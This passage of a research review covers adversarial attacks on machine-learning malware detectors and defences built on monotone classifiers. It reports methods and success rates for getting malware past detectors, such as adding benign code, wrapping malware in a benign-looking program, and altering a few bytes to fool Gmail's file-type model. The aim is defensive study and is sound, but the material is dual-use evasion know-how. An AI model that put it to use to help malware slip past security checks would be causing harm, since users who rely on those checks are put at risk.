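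Scano and colleagues disagree, at least for simple features. They record the effects in a matrix E with a row for each feature and a column for each edit. An entry is 1 if the edit adds the feature, −1 if it removes it and 0 if it does neither. If t is a list of 0s and 1s that records which edits the attacker makes, the new vector is

x′ = x + Π(Et),

where Π adjusts the result so that x′ stays within the valid feature space. In a linear detector, the gradient with respect to t is wᵀE, which gives the effect of each edit on the score with its side effects included. For a neural network, the attack applies the edits with the largest gradients and then recomputes, much as Grosse and colleagues did with single features.

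For the toy detector, the calculation is as follows.

| Edit | Features it switches on | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Add a printing library | Imports a printing library | −2 |
| Add a help file | Has a help file; is packed | −3 + 1 = −2 |

Sorting features by weight would put the help file first, even though the two edits are equally good. Scano and colleagues give a more extreme example with three features and a limit of one edit. Hiding the feature with the largest weight also adds another feature that exactly cancels the reduction in score, so an edit that lowers the score by only 0.5 is better.

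The adjustment Π matters when side effects overlap. Suppose that adding the printing library packed the program, as adding the help file does. The library alone would then lower the score by 1 and the help file alone would lower it by 2. Summing these predictions would give the ransomware a score of 2, which the detector flags. But a program can't be packed twice, so Π counts the effect of packing only once, which gives the correct score of 1.

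Scano and colleagues filled in the matrix for Drebin by simple string matching, since Drebin's features are strings. They disagree with Pierazzi and colleagues partly about the size of the edits. Pierazzi and colleagues moved whole pieces of code from benign apps into malware and estimated the side effects by putting each piece into a nearly empty app. Scano and colleagues found that these estimates left out code that the transplanting tool imported to satisfy dependencies. The attack on Drebin changed 20.7 features per app rather than the estimated 5.0, and the attack on the version of Drebin hardened by Demontis and colleagues changed 26.6 rather than 13.3.

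Scano and colleagues' smaller edits changed 1.0 and 6.2 features on average, as few as a pure feature-space attack. So the difficulty of inverting a feature mapping depends on the features and the attacker's edits, and is not a fixed property of software. Such a matrix works less well when an edit's effect varies from file to file, as it does when features are proportions. Where Scano and colleagues can only approximate the matrix and edits have unexpected side effects, they apply one edit at a time and discard those that don't help, which makes the method more like a problem-driven search.

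They also built a problem-driven version, a genetic algorithm for attackers who see only the detector's score. It changed an average of 337 components per app on a data set where the gradient-driven version changed 8.6. These figures aren't directly comparable, because the genetic algorithm faced four detectors instead of two, could make up to 300 edits, and had at most 40 queries. Still, an attacker who doesn't know which features matter will probably make many edits that contribute little to evasion.

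### When no working variant evades

All of these searches assume that there is something to find. Rullo (2026), in *Phantomware*, examines the case where there isn't. Let V(m) be the set of all variants of a malicious program m that preserve its function, and let D(m′) be 1 if the detector flags m′ and 0 if it passes it. Rullo defines the feasible evasion set as

{ m′ ∈ V(m) : D(m′) = 0 }.

If the detector flags every variant in V(m), this set is empty and no search can succeed. This happens with the toy detector at a threshold of 1, provided that the author can only add features and has no other tool for adding a help file.

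Rullo correctly reasons that the set can be empty because V(m) is discrete and highly constrained, but this gives no reason to expect evading variants of real malware to be rare. The set is empty for all malware even with a useless detector that flags every file. V(m) can also be large despite its constraints, because an attacker can add endless variations of unused content. Gimenez and colleagues observe that bloating a program can alter almost any feature that a detector collects without running the program.

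Testing can't prove that the set is empty, because nobody can list every member of V(m) and no general procedure can decide whether a given program belongs to it. A failed attack may only mean that the search was weak, as it was when Biggio and colleagues first tried to evade neural networks.

A proof of robustness is possible if it covers a stated list of edits instead of all of V(m). Gimenez and colleagues call a detector robust if, whenever it flags a program, it also flags everything the listed edits can turn that program into. They prove that a detector is robust if the edits never lower any feature and the score never falls when features rise. Any sequence of edits then leaves the score at least as high as before, so a program above the threshold stays above it. The proof needs no search and sets no limit on the number of edits.

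The proof doesn't cover edits missing from the list. Gimenez and colleagues give the example of a detector that counts calls to particular Windows functions. An attacker who replaces a call with an equivalent one lowers the count for the original function, and the proof no longer applies. Similarly, the toy ransomware would pass again at a threshold of 1 if its author found a tool that adds a help file without compressing the program.

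Rullo also argues that no finite number of attempts can guarantee success for every combination of malware, detector and attack, even when evading variants exist. This claim concerns the worst case, and evading a particular detector may take only a few attempts. An additive attack can reach at most eight versions of the toy ransomware, so trying them all takes at most eight attempts.

Operators sometimes generate evading malware to use as training data, but they can't count on any attack to supply it, particularly when they have only a few samples of a new malware family. Rullo's Phantomware avoids this problem by generating training vectors directly in the detector's internal representation. It can always produce more of them, but they don't correspond to real programs, and the method doesn't ensure that an attacker could build a file that matches one.

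## How often have attacks on working files succeeded?

Reported success rates for attacks on working files range from below 50% to 100%. They are hard to compare because each experiment has its own target and its own limits on the attacker, and researchers count successes differently. For example, they may exclude files that the editing tool failed to process, or count a program once for each run.

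### Documents

In an early attack on detectors of malicious PDF files, Xu and colleagues (2016) used a genetic search against PDFrate, a random forest, and Hidost, which fits a curved boundary between malicious and benign files. According to Pierazzi and colleagues, the attacker knew neither model and could both add and remove elements of a PDF. Xu and colleagues used a sandbox to confirm that the malicious network activity survived. The attack was later found to depend partly on spurious features, such as whether a file contained any font objects, so an operator could have disrupted it by dropping those features.

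*Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues, 2025) describes a more recent attack on the system Gmail uses to scan attachments. Running every scanner on every attachment would take too many resources, so Gmail first identifies each file's type and then sends the file to a scanner that specialises in that type. A neural network called Magika helps identify the type, reading only 1,536 bytes taken from the start, middle and end of the file. If an attacker gets Magika to misidentify a malicious PDF, the file goes to a scanner meant for another type, so the attacker doesn't have to fool the PDF scanner.

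Google had published Magika, and Gmail used the same weights, so outsiders had white-box access to this part of the system. Nasr and colleagues used gradients to choose which bytes to change. To keep the files working, they changed only bytes that don't affect what a file does, such as those in comments. On seven common formats, including PDF, changing at most 13 bytes fooled Magika in 90% of cases, and the attack always succeeded with more changes. On a broader set of 1,130 files, changing five bytes achieved the same 90% success rate when the files didn't have to keep working.

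These rates measure how often Magika misjudged a file's type, which is only one step towards getting malware delivered. The researchers report a single case of getting past the whole system, in which Gmail delivered a malicious PDF to a second account of their own. They had picked a file that popular antivirus scanners already missed. They also had to get around simpler rules that check a file's name and header, and the resulting file would open normally on only some computers. The case shows that delivery was possible but gives no success rate.

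Google has since changed the model. Retraining it from a different random starting point would have cut the attack's success with ten changed bytes from 90% to 35%, but attackers who trained several substitute models could recover most of that loss. The researchers therefore developed a stronger defence, which Gmail now uses. Against it, a well-resourced attacker who changes 50 bytes succeeds 20% of the time.

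### Android apps

Pierazzi and colleagues tested their own attack on a much larger scale. They collected about 170,000 Android apps from 2017 and 2018, a tenth of them malicious. They used these apps to train Drebin's linear detector and the hardened version by Demontis and colleagues, which spreads weight more evenly across features so that an attacker has to change more of them. The attacker had white-box access and could only add code, which came from benign apps and never ran in the modified app. To keep the result inconspicuous, each added piece could add at most one new permission, which could not be one that Android's documentation lists as dangerous.

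The attack succeeded on 100% of the apps that the detector had caught and the editing tool could process. If the tool's crashes count as failed attacks, the success rate was 80% to 90% when the attacker stopped just past the threshold. When the attacker pushed the score down to the level of a typical benign app, the rate on the same basis was 85% against the ordinary detector and 73% against the hardened one. Pierazzi and colleagues attribute the crashes to bugs in a research prototype, which a determined attacker could presumably fix.

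The hardened detector also caught less unmodified malware. At the thresholds used, it flagged 4,108 of the 5,952 malicious test apps (69%), while the ordinary detector flagged 5,330 (90%). Hardening forced the attacker to change more features, but the modified apps still looked much like benign ones in size and complexity, and most took less than 100 seconds to edit. The number of changed features, which hardening was designed to raise, was therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort.

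The added code never runs, so the malware should behave as before. The only test of this was installing and starting each app on an emulator, a kind of check Scano and colleagues consider too weak.

*REPLICANT* tests a much weaker attacker, who sees only whether the detector flags an app, not the detector's weights or scores, and can query it up to 20 times per app. Before the attack, the attacker trains a substitute detector on different data, then trains a neural network against the substitute by trial and error. At each step, the network either adds a piece of benign code or submits the app. It receives a reward for evasion and a penalty for every addition and every failed submission. The attacker can then apply the learned strategy to new apps and to detectors that weren't used in training.

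The researchers tested this attack on seven Android detectors with three sets of features, using a collection of 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024. They paired every kind of substitute with every kind of target. On average, 78.8% of the malicious apps evaded the target within 20 queries. When the substitute had the same design and features as the target, the rate was 96.6%, and the attacker needed fewer than four queries per app. An attacker who perfected each app on the substitute and then submitted it without adapting further succeeded only 43.3% of the time.

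The researchers calculated these figures without rebuilding the apps. They took the known list of features for each piece of code and worked out whether adding those features would evade the detector. Such lists can miss side effects, as Scano and colleagues found, and some of the apps would fail to build, so the success rate on working apps is probably somewhat lower.

An attacker who chose at random what benign code to add and when to submit evaded detection for 59.4% of apps, 19 percentage points below the learned attack. Being able to add benign code and try again therefore contributed more to the attack's success than choosing the code well.

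The table shows how well three attacks worked against each detector when the attacker's substitute model had the same design and features as the detector. Every detector had originally flagged all the attacked apps.

| Detector | Random additions | Attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, adapted | Learned attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin (2014) | 74% | 99% | 99% |
| Neural network by Grosse and colleagues (2016) | 58% | 95% | 97% |
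| Hardened Drebin (2017) | 54% | 99% | 98% |
| Random forest (2019) | 71% | 66% | 93% |
| RAMDA (2021) | 83% | 65% | 99.9% |
| HCC (2023) | 82% | 96% | 99% |
| DRMD (2026) | 17% | 25% | 90% |

Newer detectors are not consistently harder to evade. HCC does worse against random additions than Drebin, which is nine years older. The exception is DRMD, which was itself trained by trial and error and withstands the two simpler attacks far better than the others. The learned attack still evades DRMD 90% of the time, although the rate falls to 41% when the substitute differs from DRMD in design, features and training period.

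DRMD's advantage also depends on how the researchers label malware. In the main experiment, an app counts as malicious if at least two scanners flag it on VirusTotal, a service that runs files through many antivirus products. In a second version of the data, which required four scanners, random additions evaded DRMD 57% of the time and the learned attack evaded it every time.

### Training on the attack

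The researchers also used the attack to harden the detectors. In each of 15 rounds, they trained a white-box version of it against a detector, added every evading variant to the training data and retrained the detector. Afterwards, the white-box attack succeeded on an average of 9.9% of apps, and the attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, which the detectors had not seen in training, succeeded on 16.3%. When the detectors were trained on variants from the Pierazzi attack instead, the rates were much higher, at 62.4% and 35.6% respectively. The Pierazzi attack always takes the most promising step, so its variants are similar, and a detector trained on them learns to recognise few others.

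In the first month, hardening lowered the detectors' F1 score from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. This score combines the share of malware caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Over three years, the hardened detectors scored slightly higher than the originals, at 29.5 compared with 26.7. The benefit of hardening also varied between detectors, and HCC still missed 51% of the apps modified by Pierazzi's attack.

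A hardened detector is much weaker against additions it wasn't trained on. *REPLICANT* repeated the training with only half the pieces of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7% of the time, but one who could use all the pieces succeeded 91.3%. This is a serious limitation because real attackers can take code from any benign app, and the operator can't know which pieces they will choose.

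The researchers also combined this training with monthly updates on 400 newly labelled apps. The F1 score over three years rose to 49.0, and the white-box attack succeeded only 0.6% of the time. However, the attacker in this test kept using a strategy learned at the start and never practised on the updated detectors. Hardened detectors without updates let through only 0.1% of attacks from this kind of attacker, compared with 9.9% in the earlier test. The 0.6% is therefore weak evidence of how well the updated detectors would resist an attacker who adapts.

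### Programs watched while they run

All of these detectors examine a file without running it. Other detectors run a program in a sandbox and record its API calls. *Tarallo*, first presented in 2024, describes attacks on two neural networks that read these recordings. The attacker can add calls that have valid parameters and don't disturb the program, but can't delete the original ones, because the malware needs them.

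Malware often behaves differently from one run to the next because of timing, the state of the network, or deliberate randomness. Calls inserted to disguise the recording of one run may therefore end up in the wrong place in another. To address this, the researchers tried modifying the program based on the longest of several recordings, and also tried finding insertions that disguised all the recordings at once. They counted an attack as a success only if the modified program, when run again, produced a recording that the detector classified as benign.

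Reported success rates on working programs reach 99%. That figure comes from the test with the tightest limits on what the attacker could insert, where 72 of 73 runs succeeded. Each modified program ran five times, so the 73 runs represent only about 15 programs. The other white-box tests had success rates between 57% and 91%. The largest covered 1,571 runs, of which 65% evaded the detector.

The experiment also shows that attacks can succeed less often in working programs than in feature space. When the attacker could lengthen the recording by at most 20%, 97% of the altered recordings fooled the detector. Under the same limit, the programs built to produce such recordings fooled it in 57% of runs with one remedy and 75% with the other. The two tests used somewhat different samples, so the comparison is approximate.

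To test whether the malware still worked, the researchers checked whether the calls that appeared in every run of the original program also appeared in the runs of the modified one. In 89% of cases, all of them did. Some of the programs that failed this test may have been intact but behaved differently by chance. But a call had to appear in only one of the five modified runs to count, so the test could also pass a program that usually failed.

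In the black-box test, the attacker prepared the malware against one detector and submitted it to a second, which also examines the parameters of each call. Between 47% and 63% of runs evaded the second detector. At its recommended false positive rate of 0.1%, this detector couldn't reliably recognise even the unmodified malware, so the researchers made it stricter. It then wrongly flagged between 10% and 32.5% of benign programs, which few operators would accept.

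### A contest with unfamiliar detectors

In 2020 Microsoft and the security company CUJO AI held a contest to get 50 real Windows malware files past three learned detectors. To qualify, a detector had to have a false positive rate below 1% and miss less than 10% of malware. Entrants saw only the detectors' outputs, and a modified file counted only if it showed the same malicious behaviour as the original in a sandbox. Ceschin, Botacin and colleagues (2020), in *No Need to Teach New Tricks to Old Malware*, describe how they won, getting all 50 files past all three detectors with 741 queries.

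They used well-known techniques and computed no gradients. They began with an additive attack, appending text from benign programs and random bytes. This got 36 files past the organisers' detector and eight past another, but none past the third. They then hid each malicious file inside a second program, which defeated the organisers' detector completely. Adding unused functions to make the outer program resemble a benign one defeated another detector, and encoding the hidden file defeated the last. These later steps were not purely additive, because hiding a file also conceals its features from the detector.

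One of the three detectors was the winners' own entry, and the organisers had given everyone a copy of another, so only the third was completely unknown to them. The techniques took more skill than their simplicity suggests. The runners-up scored 47 and 44 out of a possible 150. CUJO AI's *Machine Learning Security Evasion Competition 2020 Results and Behind the Scenes* (2020) reports that about 60 people registered and five got a working file past at least one detector, though some of the 60 may never have tried.

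The contest also showed how easily a faulty check can inflate a result. During its last five days, a bug made the system accept every file as working, even if it crashed. The organisers first declared another entrant the winner and corrected the ranking only after studying his files.

The winning files also evaded some commercial products that the contestants hadn't targeted. CUJO AI submitted ten of the original files to VirusTotal, where an average of 79% of scanners flagged each one. The average fell to 62% for the winners' versions. Adding sections of meaningless data to the originals instead lowered it to 65%, and putting them in self-extracting archives lowered it to 53%. Ceschin and colleagues looked at five products whose vendors claim they use machine learning. For the two files the researchers examined most closely, all five products flagged the originals, but only two flagged the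 modified version of one file and only one flagged that of the other.

These results are six years old, so they don't measure today's products. A VirusTotal scan also differs from an installed product, which may watch what a program does once it starts. But the effect of meaningless data suggests that commercial scanners in 2020 still had the weakness Lowd and Meek found in spam filters.

Ceschin and colleagues also retrained their detector using 594 evading files from the previous year's contest. It then caught all the original malware and all of their own evading files, but it also flagged 78.54% of ordinary Windows programs, up from 0.1%. The training in *REPLICANT* reduced accuracy far less, probably because malware with added code keeps its original features, which a detector can learn to weigh more heavily. When malware is hidden inside a program that closely resembles a benign one,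 a detector that reads only the outer program has little evidence to detect it.

### What real attackers do

The contest winners did not need gradients. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) makes a similar point about attackers in general. Its co-authors include Hyrum Anderson, who helped to organise the contest, and Pierazzi, whose own attack on Android apps follows gradients. According to *Evasion Adversarial Attacks Remain Impractical Against ML-based Network Intrusion Detection Systems* (2023), Apruzzese and colleagues failed to identify any attacker who computes gradients to carry out real attacks.

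*A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) applies the argument to detectors of malicious network traffic. Outsiders can't see such a detector's gradients and usually can't send it test queries, and many traffic features constrain each other. The paper concludes that most defences against gradient attacks have large drawbacks in this field and achieve little. Its claim about real attackers relies on Apruzzese and colleagues, so it adds no evidence that attackers behaved the same way in 2026.

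Nasr and colleagues agree that very few real attackers are known to have used gradients. They give the usual explanation, that computing an attack is rarely the easiest way to reach the attacker's goal. They present Gmail as an exception, because Google had published the weights of one component, and misleading that component took less work than writing malware that could fool a specialised scanner. Attackers may therefore find gradients more useful as companies build more products from openly available models.

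The lack of known cases is weak evidence, because the most successful evasions go unnoticed. Even when investigators recover an evading file, they may not be able to tell whether its author computed the changes or found them by trial and error. The evidence that attackers use simple methods is more direct, and includes the phishing pages that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

But detectors are not safe even if real attackers never compute gradients. Random additions evaded Android detectors more often than not, and the contest winners beat three detectors with old techniques. Attackers may avoid gradients because they don't need them. Operators should therefore worry less about how attackers search than about which changes they can make. A detector that withstands the best computed attack using one set of changes may still fail against a different kind of change.

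Malware also gets past detectors without being modified by researchers. *REPLICANT* reports that detectors trained on apps from 2021 missed 36% of other malware from that year, 64% of malware from 2022, 87% from 2023 and 95% from 2024. With stricter labels that required four scanners to agree, they missed 16% of malware from 2021, 47% from 2022 and 66% from 2023.

Some of this decline probably reflects deliberate evasion, since malware authors keep adapting to avoid detection. But they also add new functions, and benign apps change too, so the figures don't measure how much of the decline is due to evasion. Pierazzi and colleagues therefore mixed apps from both years in their training and test data. If they had tested only on newer apps, they couldn't have told whether their attack had succeeded or the detector had become outdated.

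Regular updates help detectors keep up with new apps but hardly protect them from attacks. In *REPLICANT*, monthly updates on ordinary new apps raised the F1 score over three years from 26.7 to 49.8, yet the white-box attack still succeeded 98.2% of the time. Detectors without updates also became easier to attack over time. Of the malware they otherwise caught, the black-box attack got 70% of samples from their training year past them and 95% of samples from three years later, although they caught few of those later samples.

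## What does a monotone classifier guarantee?

Additive attacks work because some additions lower a classifier's score. Retraining changes which additions do this, while a monotone classifier rules them all out. To compare two feature vectors, write x ≤ x′ if every feature is at least as large in x′ as in x. A classifier f is monotone if

x ≤ x′ implies f(x) ≤ f(x′).

As before, f is the score minus the threshold, so the classifier flags x if f(x) is zero or more. Suppose it flags x, and an attacker who can only raise feature values turns x into x′. Then x ≤ x′, and therefore

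f(x′) ≥ f(x) ≥ 0,

so the classifier flags x′ too.

The proof doesn't depend on how the attacker searches, so the guarantee holds even against white-box attackers with unlimited queries. It also covers side effects of the attacker's changes, if they also only raise features.

The guarantee doesn't cover malware that the classifier already missed, or attackers who can lower a feature. It also doesn't stop additions from pushing a benign program over the threshold. Incer, Theodorides and colleagues (2018) trained a monotone detector of Windows malware in *Adversarially Robust Malware Detection Using Monotonic Classification*, and they expect attackers to have less reason to cause such false positives.

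Setting the toy detector's two negative weights to zero makes it monotone. The table shows the scores of five programs before and after this change, with the threshold still at 2.

| Program | Original score | Monotone score |
|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 5 | 5 |
| Ransomware with a printing library and a help file | 0 | 5 |
| Backup manager | 0 | 5 |
| Benign program with a start-up entry and a help file | −1 | 2 |
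| Malware whose only listed feature is a start-up entry | 2 | 2 |

The attack now fails, but the detector also flags two benign programs that it used to pass. With a threshold of 3, it would again pass the one with the start-up entry and the help file, but it would miss the malware in the last row, which it used to catch.

The backup manager has every feature of the unmodified ransomware and two more, so any monotone classifier on these five features that flags the ransomware must also flag the backup manager, whatever the threshold.

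### Making features monotone

The guarantee depends on the features as much as on the classifier. Incer and colleagues started with the yes/no features of an earlier Windows malware detector and asked which way an attacker could easily change each one without risking breaking the malware. They kept features that attackers can't easily change or can only switch on, reversed those that attackers can only switch off, and dropped those that attackers can change both ways. They kept all or part of eight of the 13 feature categories.

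A malware author can easily strip a digital signature from a program but can hardly get a trusted company to sign malware. Incer and colleagues therefore created a feature for each trusted signer that equals 1 if that signer has *not* signed the program, so removing a signature raises the feature's value. The signers have to be trustworthy because anyone can create a new key and sign a program with it. The researchers considered only signers that had signed at least 100 benign programs and no malicious ones in the training data, and then checked the list by hand.

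A monotone classifier can therefore use evidence that a program is benign, as long as attackers can't fake it. Suppose the monotone toy detector gains the feature "has no trusted signature" with a weight of 4, and the operator raises the threshold from 2 to 6. The detector still flags an unsigned program when its other features add up to at least 2 points, but it flags a signed program only when they add up to at least 6. If a trusted company has signed the backup manager, it scores 5 and passes, while the disguised ransomware scores 9 and is flagged.

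Incer and colleagues had to merge other features. The earlier detector had a separate feature for each packing tool, or packer, so an attacker who switched packers would turn one feature off and another on. Their detector instead has a single feature that is 1 if the program uses any packer. They reasoned that malware authors who already use a packer would lose something by giving it up. They also merged the features for two ways of importing the same library, because attackers can easily swap one for the other.

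They also turned counts into yes/no features. For each type of file operation and each power of two, a feature is 1 if the program performs at least that many operations. A program that opens 40 files switches on the features for 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. Opening more files can switch on the feature for 64 but can't switch any off. A feature for "between 32 and 63 files" would not be monotone, because the attacker could switch it off by opening more.

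Proportions can't be made monotone in this way. If c of the n bytes in a program's readable text have a certain value, their share is c/n. Adding k other bytes lowers the share to

c/(n + k).

If 100 of a program's 1,000 bytes have a given value, adding 1,000 bytes with other values cuts that value's share from 10% to 5%, although the attacker has removed nothing. Reversing the feature doesn't help, because adding bytes with that value raises the share. A histogram of such shares and an average have the same problem. Gimenez and colleagues instead chose 40 features by hand, such as the number of sections in a program and the total entropy, or randomness, of a section.

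Additions can lower other features too. Incer and colleagues dropped features that record short sequences of consecutive API calls because they suspected an attacker could disrupt a sequence by inserting a call that does nothing. Fleshman and colleagues found another case in MalConv, a neural network that reads the raw bytes of a program. MalConv pads short files to a fixed length with a special value, which became weak evidence of malware during training. Adding content to a file replaced some of the padding and so removed some of that evidence. They suggest preventing this by forcing the padding to contribute nothing.

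All of these choices rest on judgements about what attackers find difficult. Incer and colleagues, for instance, treat an imported library as hard to remove, but acknowledge that the program's author could probably get the same functionality another way. They aim to make evasion harder and don't claim a perfect defence.

### Non-negative weights

Once the features are monotone, the simplest monotone classifier is a linear one with no negative weights. Fleshman and colleagues train f(x) = w·x + b and reset any negative weight to zero after each training step. With non-negative features, w·x can't fall below zero, so b has to be negative or the classifier would flag everything. It flags a program if

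w·x ≥ |b|.

Features typical of benign programs get a weight of zero, but they still influence where the training algorithm sets the threshold. The other weights can also adjust to the constraint. This makes the method better than deleting the negative weights of a finished detector, as in the toy example.

The same constraint makes a neural network monotone if it applies to every layer. Each layer then computes sums with non-negative weights and passes them through an activation function such as ReLU, max(0, x). Neither step can lower the output when an input rises.

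Kouzemtchenko (2018), in *Defending Malware Classification Networks Against Adversarial Perturbations with Non-Negative Weight Restrictions*, applied non-negative weights to the Android network by Grosse and colleagues. An ordinary network can learn a rule such as "flag the app if it has A and B but not C", which an attacker can evade by switching on C. With non-negative weights, the network can still combine features with "and" and "or", but it can't use "not".

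Kouzemtchenko also tried penalising negative weights during training instead of forbidding them. The best network trained this way did worse on every measure than the one with the hard constraint, possibly because later layers can multiply a small negative weight into a large negative effect. Penalties designed to address this did not significantly improve the results.

Sartor, Sinigaglia and Susto (2025) point out in *Advancing Constrained Monotonic Neural Networks* that training usually applies monotonicity penalties only at the examples in the data set, so the network may not be monotone elsewhere. This makes penalties a poor fit for security, since attackers deliberately look for unusual inputs.

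Hard constraints also limit what a network can compute. ReLU is a convex function, and a ReLU network with non-negative weights can compute only convex functions. Its score halfway between two inputs is therefore at most the average of their scores. Suppose an operator wants to flag programs that open more than 100 files and also contact more than 100 servers. A program that opens 1,000 files and contacts no servers should pass, and so should one that contacts 1,000 servers and opens no files. If the network passes both, it must also pass a program that opens 500 files and contacts 500 servers, which the operator wants to flag.

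Turning the counts into yes/no features, as Incer and colleagues did, avoids this problem. If a and b are each 1 when the corresponding count exceeds 100 and 0 otherwise, then max(0, a + b − 1) is 1 only when both counts exceed 100. Changing the activation functions also solves the problem. Sartor and colleagues prove that a network with non-negative weights and three hidden layers can match any monotone function on any finite set of points if its layers alternate between max(0, x) and min(0, x) as activation functions.

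### Trees and execution logs

Incer and colleagues used decision trees, which don't have the convexity problem. Their classifier adds up the outputs of 1,000 trees. Each tree applies a series of tests to a program's features and outputs a number. XGBoost, the software they used to train the classifier, can keep every tree monotone by limiting these numbers.

Suppose a tree's first split depends on whether a program deletes backups. The software might set a limit of 1, so that every path on the "no" side ends in a number of at most 1 and every path on the "yes" side ends in a number of at least 1. The limit also applies to later splits in each branch, which may tighten it. If an attacker switches the feature on, the program moves from the "no" side to the "yes" side, and the tree's output can't fall. The sum of several such trees can't fall either.

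*Monotonic models for real-time dynamic malware detection* (Chistyakov, Lobacheva and colleagues, 2018) describes a monotone detector that reads a log of system events while a program runs on the user's computer and can stop the program as soon as its score crosses a threshold. An ordinary detector may flag a program after one line of the log and clear it after the next. With a monotone detector, new lines cannot lower the score, so a flagged program stays flagged.

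To achieve this, Chistyakov and colleagues had to make every step from the log to the score monotone. They started from an existing detector, which first turned the log into a graph linking each type of event to its arguments, such as file names. This step was already monotone, since a new log line can only add to the graph. The next step extracted patterns from the graph, and a new line could change which patterns counted. They therefore redefined a pattern as any set of event types together with all the arguments they share. A new argument now only extends some patterns, and a new event type creates additional ones.

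The detector then converts each pattern into a list of numbers, and Chistyakov and colleagues replaced the weights in this step with their absolute values. The original detector combined the lists by taking the minimum, maximum and average of each number across the patterns. A new pattern can lower a minimum or an average but not a maximum, so they kept only the maximum. They tried several monotone designs for the final classifier, including a linear one and a deep network.

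These changes reduce accuracy on complete logs somewhat, but they let an analyst see which events raised the score. In the log of one ransomware program, the score rose as the program modified and renamed one file after another, and crossed the threshold after about 350 events. Stopping the program at that point would have saved the remaining files.

### Sums and maximums

The maximum also solves the problem that Lowd and Meek exploited in spam filters. In the neural networks that Herzog and colleagues examined, the first layer adds up the features' contributions in several sums, called channels. If feature s contributes w_sj to channel j, an app with the set of features S has

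r_j = Σ w_sj, summed over every s in S.

Adding a feature t changes the channel by w_tj, so a negative w_tj cancels evidence.

Constraining only the last layer doesn't stop additions from lowering the score, although Fleshman and colleagues state that a network needs non-negative values only in the last layer's inputs and weights. Suppose the toy detector passes its original weighted sum, including the negative weights, through a single channel, max(0, w·x), which the last layer multiplies by 1. The channel and the last weight are both non-negative, but adding the printing library and the help file still lowers the ransomware's score from 5 to 0. The condition is sufficient only if additions can't lower the last layer's inputs. Fleshman and colleagues constrained every layer in their own experiments.

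Herzog and colleagues replace the sum with a maximum. In their detector, MalSets, a text encoder turns each feature's name into a list of numbers, and a small neural network φ converts that list into the feature's contribution to each channel. For an app with features S, channel j is

r_j(S) = max φ_j(s), taken over every s in S.

If the attacker adds a set of features o, the channel becomes

r_j(S ∪ o) = max( r_j(S), r_j(o) ) ≥ r_j(S).

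Adding features doesn't remove the app's strongest feature in the channel, so the maximum changes only if an added feature is stronger. In the toy example, the ransomware's two features contribute 3 and 2. Adding features that contribute −2 and −3 leaves the maximum at 3 but lowers the sum from 5 to 0.

The maximum isn't enough on its own, because the last layer may treat some channels as signs of a benign app. An attacker who can't lower any channel can still raise those. MalSets therefore gives every channel a non-negative weight in the last layer, so that the score

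f(S) = Σ w_j r_j(S) + b

can't fall when the attacker adds features. The network φ needs no constraint and may contain negative weights, because it processes each feature separately and an addition doesn't change what it computes for the others.

A sum is also safe if no feature can contribute a negative amount and the last layer has no negative weights. The table lists the combinations.

| How features combine in a channel | Last layer's weights | Can an addition lower the score? |
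|---|---|---|
| Sum of positive and negative contributions | Any | Yes |
| Sum of positive and negative contributions | Non-negative | Yes |
| Sum of non-negative contributions | Any | Yes |
| Sum of non-negative contributions | Non-negative | No |
| Maximum | Any | Yes |
| Maximum | Non-negative | No |

Herzog and colleagues tested all six combinations with the white-box attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, allowing up to 100 pieces of benign code per app. On average, at least 96% of detected malware got past each design marked "yes", and none got past those marked "no".

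Bakaev, Brunck and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the depth of monotone ReLU neural networks and ICNNs* that a ReLU network with non-negative weights can't approximate the maximum of two numbers arbitrarily well, however many layers it has. In these networks, raising one input can never reduce the effect of another. A maximum doesn't have this property. The maximum of 2 and 1 rises if the first number rises, but if the second number is raised to 3, a small rise in the first has no effect. Designers who want a maximum therefore have to build it into the network.

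MalSets can also use features that first appeared after training, because the text encoder accepts any feature name. Detectors with a fixed feature list ignore any feature not on it, so a new sign of malware can't raise their score.

### Is every robust detector monotone?

Gimenez and colleagues prove that monotone features and a monotone classifier make a detector robust. They also claim a converse, that every robust detector can be rewritten as a monotone classifier on suitably processed features. If they are right, a monotone detector could match the accuracy of any robust detector.

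Formally, the converse takes a robust classifier f and a feature mapping φ. It states that there are functions g and h such that, for every program P,

f(φ(P)) = f(h(g(φ(P)))),

and that the combined function f(h(·)) is monotone. Here g turns the old features into new ones, and f(h(·)) is the classifier that reads them.

The proof ranks feature vectors by their scores and relies on the false claim that an attacker's edits can never lower a robust detector's score. The definition of robustness only requires a flagged program to stay flagged. For example, the monotone toy detector, which has a threshold of 2, could be changed so that a help file subtracts 1 from any score of 3 or more. Adding a help file would then lower the ransomware's score from 5 to 4, but it could never bring a flagged program below 2. The changed detector would be robust against additions even though its score isn't monotone.

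The formula still holds, but only because it holds for every classifier, robust or not. Let g(x) be the score f(x), and let h(s) be any feature vector whose score is s. Then f(h(s)) = s, which is monotone in s. The same construction works for the original toy detector, which an attacker can evade with two additions. A monotone classifier gives no guarantee against the attacker's edits unless they leave the new features at least as high as before, and the formula doesn't require that.

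The argument works if it uses the detector's decision instead of its score. Let the only new feature be 1 if the detector flags the program and 0 if it doesn't. If the detector is robust, no edit on the list can change this feature from 1 to 0, so the feature is monotone, and so is the rule "flag the program if the feature is 1". Every robust detector can therefore be rewritten in monotone form, as Gimenez and colleagues claim, but this does little more than restate the definition, because the new feature is the robust detector's own decision and computing it requires already having that detector.

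Monotone scores have an advantage over monotone decisions if the operator may change the threshold. In the last toy example, the ransomware could evade detection at a threshold of 5 by adding a help file. A score is monotone exactly when the decision is monotone at every threshold. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (Wurm, 2025) uses this equivalence to convert questions about monotone scores into questions about monotone decisions. Herzog and colleagues first cite Gimenez and colleagues as having shown that robustness requires a monotone score, but later correctly call the monotone score the stronger property.

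The harder problem is finding useful features that attackers can't lower. Gimenez and colleagues propose a method, ERDALT, that learns them from examples of attacks. It puts a linear layer L in front of a monotone network. For example, replacing a call to a Windows function with an equivalent one lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1, but their sum stays the same, so L can use the sum as a feature. During training, ERDALT penalises L whenever a change δ from one of the example attacks makes an output of L(δ) negative.

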